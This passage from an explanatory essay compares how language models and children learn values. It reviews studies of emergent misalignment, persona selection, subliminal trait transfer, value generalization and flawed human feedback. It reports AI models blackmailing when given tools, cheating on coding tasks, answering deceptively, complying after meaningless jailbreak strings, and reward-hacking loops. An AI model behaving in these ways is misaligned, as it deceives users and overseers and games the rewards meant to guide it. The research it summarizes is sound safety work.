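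The stories had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. The model trained on good examples did best, and the one trained on bad examples did worst. But the difference was smaller than in earlier work by Tice and colleagues, who created the documents. They reported about 75% good answers after good examples and 60% after bad ones.

The difference mostly disappeared on tests that were less similar to the training documents. In seven tests of chat behavior, models trained on either set of stories behaved at least as well as a model trained on none, and on most tests the choice of set made no difference. On a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the model trained on bad examples did better. On tasks such as coding problems that the models could pass only by cheating, average scores didn't differ significantly.

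This fits poorly with the idea that AI models learn from role models as children do. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of stories may have made AI misbehavior more prominent to the model, so that later training improved its behavior more efficiently. A child might also learn from a bad example, but usually because the story or an adult makes clear that it is bad.

The two companies' results don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic's main test was blackmail, one of the few tests on which good stories did better than bad ones at OpenAI. Anthropic's documents also described a particular character in depth, and its reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, while OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. But OpenAI's documents explained why the AI made its choice, so adding reasons to a story isn't enough by itself.

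Rewarding good conduct directly may carry over better than stories do. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave a model realistic scenarios and reinforced beneficial traits. They report that the model improved on dozens of measures, including some in areas outside the training, and that the improvements persisted when they pressured the model to misbehave.

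### From one act to a whole character

People readily infer character from a single act. Someone who sees a man kick a dog will probably expect him to be unkind to people too. Children may infer their own character the same way. In 1980, Joan Grusec and Erica Redler got children to share, then told some that they were the kind of people who like to help and praised others only for the act. Eight-year-olds who heard about their character were more generous in new situations, although the results differed for younger and older children.

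Language models seem to generalize from acts to character in a similar way. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. Afterward, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance.

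In a control experiment, the examples contained the same insecure code, but the user requested it for a security course, and the broad misbehavior largely disappeared. So what the model learned depended on what the code implied about the person writing it.

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), proposes that a language model learns in pretraining to imitate many characters, or personas, much as a novelist does. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response, so developers should predict the example's effect by asking what sort of character that is.

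The nursery school odds calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1:1,000 that the Assistant is malicious, and a malicious assistant is twice as likely as a well-meaning one to slip a given flaw into someone's code. Ten examples of such flaws multiply the odds by 1,024, bringing them to about even. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1:1,000.

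The same calculation also shows that the explanation has to assume an initial preference. A decent assistant with one bad habit, limited to code, would produce all 6,000 examples too, so the outcome depends on whether the model initially favored that assistant or a malicious one. This preference is an inductive bias, and it plausibly comes from human text, in which people who secretly sabotage strangers' software are rarely kind in other ways.

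Marks and colleagues apply their account to other odd results. A model that learns to use archaic names for birds may also state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the 19th century. A model trained on statements that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German will answer in German when told to act as Pangolin, even if its training included no examples of Pangolin's answers.

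They also compare training to raising a child. Praising a child for bullying teaches the child to bully, but praising the child for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting. Developers can apply this through inoculation prompting, which adds a request for bad behavior to the training prompt so that the behavior no longer implies bad character.

Emergent misalignment fits human research on how people judge others better than research on how people change. A programmer who writes insecure code for a month because an employer pays for it probably won't come to admire dictators. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested thousands of schoolchildren for cheating, lying and stealing, and found that dishonesty in one situation only weakly predicted dishonesty in another. People's conduct is less consistent than the characters that others infer from it. If post-training selects a character,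 a model may change more like a fictional character than like a child.

Most of the evidence for the persona selection model existed before Marks and colleagues described it, so they fitted their account to known results. They also made testable predictions. One is that a model trained to claim it doesn't know the contents of its confidential instructions will become more likely to lie in general, unlike a model trained to say that it can't disclose them. Another, for which they cited Tice and colleagues, is that models will learn from good role models in training text. OpenAI's results the following month supported this second prediction on tests that closely resembled the training documents, but not on tests that were less similar.

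### Rival explanations

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. The paper also warns that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially when researchers re-score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. A single rate may not distinguish bad intentions from a general loss of ability, and models trained on different bad examples can misbehave in different ways.

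One rival explanation is that training a model to write insecure code changes weights that also affect its other answers, so it can misbehave broadly without having to infer anything about a character. Another is that general harmfulness is simpler to learn than harmfulness in one area. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found that a model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine if they penalized changes to its answers on other topics, but that becoming generally harmful was the more efficient and stable solution.

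Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to separate inference about character from by-products of training. The experiments used one model with 14 billion weights:

1. Before any harmful training, Nadaf had the model process the same responses twice. The instructions described the speaker as reckless the first time and as careful the second time.
2. Since the words of each response were identical, differences in the model's internal activity had to come from what it had been told about the speaker. Nadaf summarized these differences as a few directions in the activity, separately for four subjects, including code and sports.
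3. The directions for different subjects overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.
4. Nadaf then trained the model on harmful examples while blocking these directions. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, but blocking random directions made no difference.
5. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers without any harmful training, up to 45.4% of the time.

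The harmful training therefore seems to have used something like a concept of a reckless speaker that the model already had. Consistent with this, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before narrow training could predict which evaluation questions it would answer badly afterward.

But Nadaf's results don't clearly favor inference about character. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the intervention may have disrupted more than its representation of the speaker. More importantly, training on secretly insecure code didn't produce more misaligned answers than training on code for a security course. The rate was 1.8% to 5.2% for the secretly insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational code. In the first training step, the secretly insecure code did push the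 model further toward misaligned answers than the educational code, but only by about 7%, and ordinary chat pushed it further still. The model had already gone through post-training, so the experiments can't show that the concept came from human text.

### Generalizing in ways people would not

Some of what models learn has no obvious human counterpart. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on those lists, and it began to name owls as its favorite animal far more often, although the lists never mentioned animals. This happened only when both models started from the same or very similar weights. A child who copied out a teacher's multiplication tables would not pick up the teacher's favorite animal. The effect depends on how neural networks work, as one would expect if models and people have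 different learning biases.

Safety training can also fail to carry over to situations where a person's moral learning would. A person who has learned not to help with a crime doesn't need separate practice at refusing when they have tools. Most of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chats, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why it didn't prevent blackmail when the models could use tools. When they added descriptions of tools to some of the training chats, the models improved faster on the blackmail tests and similar ones, even though the tools were no use for the requests in those chats.

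Models also fail in stranger ways. Marks and colleagues describe a model that privately worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 is correct, answered that it is incorrect, and then apologized and changed its answer. Meaningless strings of characters can also make some models comply with requests they would normally refuse.

Marks and colleagues don't think these cases refute their account. They compare the model to a novelist who intends to write a convincing character but lacks the skill, or writes while drunk. The reply is reasonable for arithmetic mistakes, since a novelist who can't do arithmetic can't write a convincing mathematician. But it makes the account hard to test unless researchers say beforehand which failures come from the character and which from the model. *A Case for Model Persona Research* allows for more differences between personas and people. Researchers can use their experience with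 humans to reason about human-like personas, but some important personas may be specific to AI.

### Seeing the same things as similar

Whether a learner applies a moral lesson to a new case depends on which cases it treats as similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, asked whether an AI agent learns human values faster and more safely if it judges similarity as people do. They began with a mathematical argument. In its simplest form, a learner knows the teacher's scores for two actions and predicts the score of a third:

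predicted score = c × (first score + second score) / (1 + p)

Here c measures how similar the new action is to each of the known ones, and p measures how similar the known ones are to each other. Negative scores mean an action is bad. Suppose the teacher scores stealing candy at −30 and stealing a coin at −20, and the new action is stealing a pen. If the teacher's own similarities are c = 0.6 and p = 0.5, the formula gives −20. A learner that sees less similarity between stealing the pen and the other thefts, with c = 0.2, predicts only −6.7 and may go on to steal the pen. A learner that agrees with the teacher about c but sets p at 0.9 predicts −15.8. Both learners differ from the teacher by 0.4 on one similarity, but the error is larger when they disagree about how the new action relates to the known ones.

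Wynn and colleagues then tested this on 50 descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. Two hundred people judged how similar the actions were, and another 200 rated them on morality, honesty, fairness and seven other scales. Simple learning agents received similarity judgments from a range of language models. Each agent practiced on 25 actions, with the human ratings as rewards, and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

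Agents whose similarity judgments were more like humans' generally chose better new actions. The correlation was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. Human-like judgments did not help with the difficulty of an action, which is not really a moral value. On new actions, an agent that judged similarity by the length of the descriptions averaged 52 out of 100 for morality, compared with 71 for an agent that used the human judgments.

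The results on safety during learning were less clear. For morality, agents with more human-like similarities got higher average scores while learning, but they also chose bad actions, defined as those people rated below 50, slightly more often. Wynn and colleagues explain that these agents chose more actions just below the cutoff and far fewer terrible ones.

In this case, theory predicted the result before the experiment. But the theory applies to any teacher and learner, so the experiment doesn't test a finding about how children acquire values. People who judge how similar two thefts are may also be thinking partly about how wrong they are. If so, their similarity judgments already contained some information about how wrong the actions were. The language models learned their similarity judgments from human text, which explains why these matched people's to the extent that they did. When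 Wynn and colleagues let chatbots choose the actions directly, most averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run, so the task was too easy to show much about them.

The study is more useful for measuring and reducing a difference in bias. When the researchers gradually shifted a language model's similarities toward the human ones, its agent improved. But every agent received human ratings as its reward, so the experiment shows only how quickly agents learned what people approve of.

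### Learning generosity by watching

A University of Washington team took its idea more directly from research on children. Earlier work at the university had found that 19-month-olds from Latino and Asian households were more likely to behave altruistically than other toddlers. Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist on the team, says children's values are "more 'caught' than 'taught'" because children absorb how people around them act. In a paper published in December 2025, the team asked whether an AI agent could also pick up a group's values by observing it.

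The researchers recruited 190 white and 110 Latino adults to play a version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which players deliver as much onion soup as they can. Participants could give onions to another player who had further to walk, but they would then deliver less soup themselves. The other player was a program that asked for help. On average, the Latino group gave away more onions.

A separate AI agent learned from each group by inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the rewards that would explain observed behavior. Roughly, each agent estimated how much weight players gave to the other player's soup compared with their own, as a child in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model infers how much adults care about their relatives. The agent that had observed the Latino group gave away more onions when it played. It was also more generous in a new situation, where agents decided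 whether to donate money to someone in need.

The research on toddlers came first and suggested both the method and the kind of groups to compare. But the prediction that AI agents would learn similarly was unlikely to be wrong. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards behind observed behavior, so an agent that watches more generous people should become more generous. The donation test is more informative because it checks whether generosity with onions transfers to money, although that transfer depends on how the researchers represented the two situations to the agent. Human text doesn't explain why the agents' results match the human ones, because the agents learned from records of play.

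The study is therefore good evidence that an AI system can acquire a simple value from human conduct even though it is built very differently from a child, but not that the agents learn in the same way children do. A child has to notice generosity among everything else that adults do, while these agents learned from a game in which generosity was the main thing that could vary. The method would also teach selfishness equally well if the people the agents learned from were selfish.

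### Which values go together

If models organize values as people do, teaching one value should strengthen the values that people associate with it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained separate copies of four models, each on one of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. Some copies learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and others from examples of good answers. The researchers then tested how each copy acted in more than 11,000 scenarios in which two values conflicted.

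The researchers scored one value's effect on another as the share of the remaining gap to 100% that training closed. Suppose a model chooses the honest action in 60% of the relevant scenarios, and training on fairness raises this to 70%. Training has closed 10 points of a 40-point gap, so the score is 0.25. If training lowers the rate instead, the score is the share of the original 60% that is lost, with a minus sign.

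The similarity of two values' descriptions barely predicted these effects, with a correlation of only 0.05. The similarity of the model's internal activity when it applied the two values was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45, but still left most of the variation unexplained. A developer who reads two value statements and guesses that teaching one will help with the other could easily be wrong. Liu and colleagues cite work in which training a model to be more empathetic made it more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

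They also compared three ways of sorting values into groups. LitmusValues uses categories based on theories of human values, including the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's. Values in the Wild groups values by the wording of their descriptions. The researchers built the third, ValueMap, from the internal activity of a language model. The scores in the table measure how well each grouping matched the actual effects of training, in standard deviations above a random grouping.

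| Grouping | Basis | Trained on pairs of answers | Trained on good examples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueMap | Activity in a model | 2.15–3.02 | 1.51–2.31 | 2.61 |
| LitmusValues | Theories of human values | 1.50–2.12 | 0.72–0.95 | 1.62 |
| Values in the Wild | Wording of descriptions | 0.93–1.11 | 0.40–0.83 | 0.95 |

This is the fairest of these comparisons between human findings and models because psychologists developed their theories of human values long before these models existed, and nobody adjusted the LitmusValues categories to fit the results. The categories predicted the effects of training better than wording did, and for one model trained on pairs of answers they did about as well as ValueMap (2.12 against 2.15). Overall, though, a grouping taken from a model was clearly better, even for models outside the source model's family. That favors studying models directly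 when developers can.

Training on human text is a likely reason the human categories worked at all. People who write about loyalty often also write about trust, and a model trained on their writing can learn that the two go together. The four models came from two developers, but all learned from large amounts of human writing. They also represented the values in very similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.84 between their patterns of similarity.

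The comparison covers only part of Schwartz's theory. He arranged human values in a circle where neighboring values support each other and opposite values conflict, so people who care most about power tend to care less about the welfare of others. The theory predicts that teaching a model to seek power would weaken its concern for others more than its desire for achievement, which is next to power on the circle. Liu and colleagues' method could test this because it measures losses as well as gains, but the grouping scores show only whether similar values have similar effects.

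## What research on humans says about the teacher

The objection from different learning biases is about learners, but human values also reach an AI system through the people who teach it by rating its answers, correcting its mistakes and writing its instructions. These teachers' minds are the same whatever the system's architecture, so findings about how people teach could help AI developers even if findings about how children learn did not.

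Chris van Merwijk granted that different inductive biases might make his post irrelevant. He still thought that information about values is more likely to get lost if developers collect feedback in a form that doesn't suit the way people normally express their values. He was not certain of this and gave no evidence for it.

The usual format for giving AI systems human feedback differs from how people teach in ordinary life. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people typically compare two answers or two clips of behavior, and developers train the system to produce the kind they prefer. Each choice carries at most one bit of information. A parent who picks one of 1,000 possible explanations for a scolding can convey up to about 10 bits, if the child understands the explanation.

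### A robot that misread its teachers

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied what people try to say with rewards alone. They asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The teachers could only send rewards between −1 and 1, by dragging a mouse. They could click on an object to attach a reward to it, but the robot's algorithm ignored the object and applied every reward to what the robot had just done.

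Although the instructions described the rewards as feedback, 15 of the 18 people rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf in front of the robot. The robot had not yet used the object, so they were apparently telling it what to use next. The algorithm instead treated each reward as feedback on the robot's last action, which might have been turning toward the shelf.

About 70% of the rewards people gave the robot were positive. Most people gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly. They may have wanted to encourage it. They may also have stopped criticizing it because it showed no immediate reaction when they did.

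The teachers adapted to some extent. They gave more rewards once they noticed that the robot was learning, and many stopped clicking on objects when clicking had no effect. All but one taught the robot the task despite the misunderstandings.

Thomaz and her colleagues then planned a new version with a separate button for guidance. The robot would also try to undo an action after criticism, and look back and forth between objects when it was unsure. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, a robot designed around people's teaching habits learned more quickly and effectively. This supports van Merwijk's claim, because the teachers knew no more about baking than before, but more of their knowledge reached the robot. However, a cake recipe is much easier to specify than a set of values.

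### A loop of praise

Teachers and learners can also disagree about what a reward is. A learner can treat praise as something to collect, or as a message that it did the right thing. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach.

Their example is a dog called Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along a garden path into the house. Suppose the path takes four steps. The owner gives each correct step praise worth 1 point and each step back a scolding worth −0.5. A detour of one step back and one step forward again then earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, so

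total reward = 4 + 0.5 × number of detours

| Fido's route | Steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight into the house | 4 | 4 |
| Two detours, then the house | 8 | 5 |
| Ten detours, then the house | 24 | 9 |
| Detours forever | No end | Grows without limit |

If Fido reads the feedback as messages, he learns from one scolding that stepping back was wrong, and he goes inside. If he is patient and treats the feedback only as points to collect, he never goes inside, because that would end the praise. The owner could prevent this by rewarding him only for going inside, or by making each scolding outweigh the praise for a step.

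People who understand reinforcement learning make this mistake too. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

In the first experiment, 39 people responded to single steps by virtual dogs on a small grid, with feedback ranging from a mild shock to a few treats. The feedback from 36 of them contained at least one loop of steps that would earn a dog a net reward. Ho and colleagues counted a loop that mixed scolding with praise only if the participant had also indicated that a dog would accept such a mixture.

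The feedback mostly followed two patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as Fido's owner does. Sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. A dog that collects points could exploit this second pattern by walking back and forth.

In later experiments, people spent ten simulated days teaching learning algorithms to keep a dog on a path and get it into a house. They could teach the whole task to algorithms that treated feedback as messages. With algorithms that maximized reward, they generally got the dog to stay on the path but often failed to get it into the house. The better an algorithm was at maximizing reward, the worse people tended to do at teaching it. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

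In simulations, a teacher who saved the large reward for the end could train every one of these algorithms. But people did not cut their rewards for the intermediate steps any further when an algorithm exploited those rewards, and in one experiment they gave more to some of the best reward maximizers.

This seems to conflict with the kitchen study, where teachers did adapt. Both results could hold if people readily change how much feedback they give but not what they mean by it. The dogs were virtual, and a real dog would get tired or hungry. The experiments therefore show a strong habit in teachers, but they don't show that pets and children commonly fall into such loops.

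### Judging decisions or outcomes

When people compare two clips of behavior, a developer needs a theory of what makes them prefer one. The usual theory is that each clip has a score and that people tend to choose the higher one:

probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The disagreement is about the score. Most methods use the total reward within the clip, which researchers call its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose regret, which measures how far the behavior falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results,

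regret = value at the start − (reward in the clip + value at the end)

The value of a position is the most reward anyone could still collect from there. A clip's score is its negative regret, so less regret means a higher score.

Suppose a walker is five steps from home and loses a point with every step. In clip A she walks two steps toward home, and in clip B two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual theory predicts that people will choose each half the time. But while both clips start at a value of −5, A ends at −3 and B ends at −7. The regret is 0 for A and 4 for B, so the formula predicts that people will choose A about 98% of the time.

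Knox and colleagues also describe one car speeding toward a wall it hasn't hit yet and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher total reward, because only the second has lost any points so far, but the second does better when judged by regret. When the researchers collected comparisons from people in a simple computer game, regret predicted them better than total reward did, and training based on regret produced behavior that served people's interests better.

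This matters for values because people often judge a decision separately from its result. Someone might approve of a doctor who chose the right treatment even though the patient died, and disapprove of a drunk driver who got home safely. A developer who assumed that people rate only results could train an AI to make reckless decisions like the driver's.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* acknowledges that it assumes people can recognize good decisions when they see them. People are less able to do this when they know less about the task. For example, a rater who can't tell whether a piece of code is secure can't judge whether writing it that way was a mistake. As AI systems take on work their raters don't understand, research on how people judge familiar decisions will be less useful for understanding the raters' feedback.

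Developers can also misuse a correct judgment. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people's comparisons reflect regret but developers treat the learned scores as rewards. In the garden path example, suppose a correct step has a regret of 0 and a step back has a regret of 1.5, so their scores are 0 and −1.5. Adding 1 point to every step gives 1 and −0.5, which match the owner's praise and scolding. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't distinguish the two scales, because the extra points cancel out. But a detour of one step back and one correct step totals −1.5 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second. A learner that takes the best-rated step goes home on either scale, while one that adds up the ratings may never get there on the second.

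### Feedback for language models

The choice between these theories matters less when people compare two complete chatbot answers, because each answer counts as a single decision. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the choice would matter more for feedback on long conversations or tasks with many steps.

But feedback on chatbots has its own problems. One is that people behave differently when they know they are teaching. In 2024, Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool had people respond to offers in the ultimatum game. Participants who believed their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers, although this cost them money. They apparently wanted the AI to learn fairness.

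A developer who used this feedback to learn which offers people would normally accept would get the wrong answer, but the feedback might be a better guide to how people think an AI should behave. As in the experiments with virtual dogs, people used feedback to tell the learner what to do.

Raters also differ in how they apply written principles. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite Buyl and colleagues (2025), who found that raters have substantial discretion in deciding which answer is more helpful, harmless or honest, and that their judgments often vary. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite D'Alonzo and colleagues (2026), who treat feedback as a survey. On this view, raters' responses depend partly on how the question is worded, and there may be no stable preference for the developer to measure.

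This weakens van Merwijk's view that values are information stored in the brain that a good method can extract. If people partly form their judgments as they answer, changing the format may change the values themselves as well as how completely people convey them.

The human teacher is also only part of how current models learn values. In Anthropic's experiments on teaching reasons, Claude wrote and revised the training examples. Research on human raters has little bearing on that step, but it still applies to how people write the principles and check the results.

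### Change the learner or train the teacher

People developed their teaching habits with human learners. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) contrasts people's failure to teach simple reinforcement learners on a small grid with research in which people taught simple concepts to other people almost optimally. Human learners help by trying to work out what the teacher means. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates disapproval to work as well as a harmful one.

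The feedback people naturally give can therefore mislead a learner that doesn't interpret it as a person would. Parents' habits work partly because children share their assumptions about what praise and scolding mean, so the objection from different learning biases applies to teaching as well.

A language model has learned from text full of people who praise and scold one another, so it can probably work out what a user's criticism means in a conversation. But training with rewards strengthens whatever produced the rewarded answer, whether or not the model understood what the rater meant. A model could therefore respond sensibly to criticism in conversation and still learn something the rater didn't intend from similar criticism in training.

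An artificial feedback format can even remove a distortion found in natural teaching. Sophie's teachers praised too much for an algorithm that interpreted every reward literally. If they had compared two attempts instead, equal generosity toward both would have canceled out, although comparisons leave out the teacher's explanation.

Developers can respond by designing the learner around people's habits or by training people to give the feedback an algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took the second approach, without trying to change what people valued. They taught participants the rewards in a delivery game, then tested three ways to make their comparisons more closely follow either total reward or regret.

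| Change | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Learner treats rewards as messages | People could teach it the whole path task | It must know how people use rewards |
| Learner accepts guidance and shows its uncertainty | Faster and more effective learning | Designers must anticipate what teachers want to say |
| Raters see each clip's total reward or regret | Comparisons fit the chosen theory better | Developers don't normally know the true rewards |
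| Raters learn to calculate total reward or regret | Comparisons fit better in the same game | Only the training on total reward carried over to a new game |
| Raters answer a reworded question | Comparisons sometimes fit better | The effect was reliable only for some theories and settings |

The training experiment had just ten people in each group, and comparisons that fit a theory better did not always lead to better learning. Comparisons from people trained to use regret produced nearly optimal behavior more often than those from untrained people. Training people to use total reward made their comparisons fit that theory better, but the resulting behavior was comparatively poor.

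In the new game, people trained to use regret made comparisons that fit it no better than untrained people's did. They also reported more trouble concentrating than people trained to use total reward, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculations tired them. Knox and colleagues had found that people's comparisons fit regret better than total reward without such training, so asking people to calculate regret may replace an easy judgment with tiring arithmetic.

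The evidence favors adapting the learner where people have a strong and consistent habit, such as using praise as a message. Ho and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which people found machines easier to teach when the machines interpreted feedback this way. Training teachers makes more sense where their habits lead them to teach badly, such as when they have to judge work they don't understand. Both approaches need research on people, though much of it would be about how adults teach rather than how children learn.

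### Teachers who expect to be contradicted

All these methods treat the teacher's values as the target. But Gopnik thinks caregivers pass on values to children while also expecting them to question those values and sometimes reject them. Each generation faces new circumstances, so it needs some new goals and norms. Caregivers make this possible by giving children a protected place to experiment.

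She also doubts that people know their own goals well enough to give an AI a fixed target to learn. She would rather write her column than scroll through alarming news, but she scrolls anyway. An AI that learned her values from her clicks would infer that she wanted more alarming news.

Her proposal gives developers a different standard of success. A parent in 1850 who had made a child's values permanent might have preserved views about slavery and women's rights that few people now defend. Similarly, an AI that could never revise what its raters taught it would preserve their mistakes. Caregiving also suggests letting the learner practice first where mistakes do little harm, then giving it more freedom as its judgment improves.

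But Gopnik's proposal doesn't specify which revisions a developer should accept, and it includes no training method or experiment. Parents can risk letting a teenager reject their values partly because one teenager has little power and lives among other people who can object. A developer may run many copies of an AI at once, and they could all make the same bad revision. Gopnik says children's changed goals have by and large served the whole community, "at least, so far".

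In the German twin study, parents' values mattered little beyond genes, so it is also unclear how much caregivers contribute to the result. If children turn out well mainly because of how they respond to care, copying what caregivers do won't be enough.

Gopnik compares people to caregivers and AI to a child. For a very capable AI, the reverse comparison may be more useful. She describes care as unequal, in that a father looks after a helpless infant without bargaining for anything in return and comes to count the infant's interests among his own. People would want a powerful AI to treat them somewhat like that. A father comes to care this way through some mix of what he learns and what he was born with, so the objection from different learning biases applies here.
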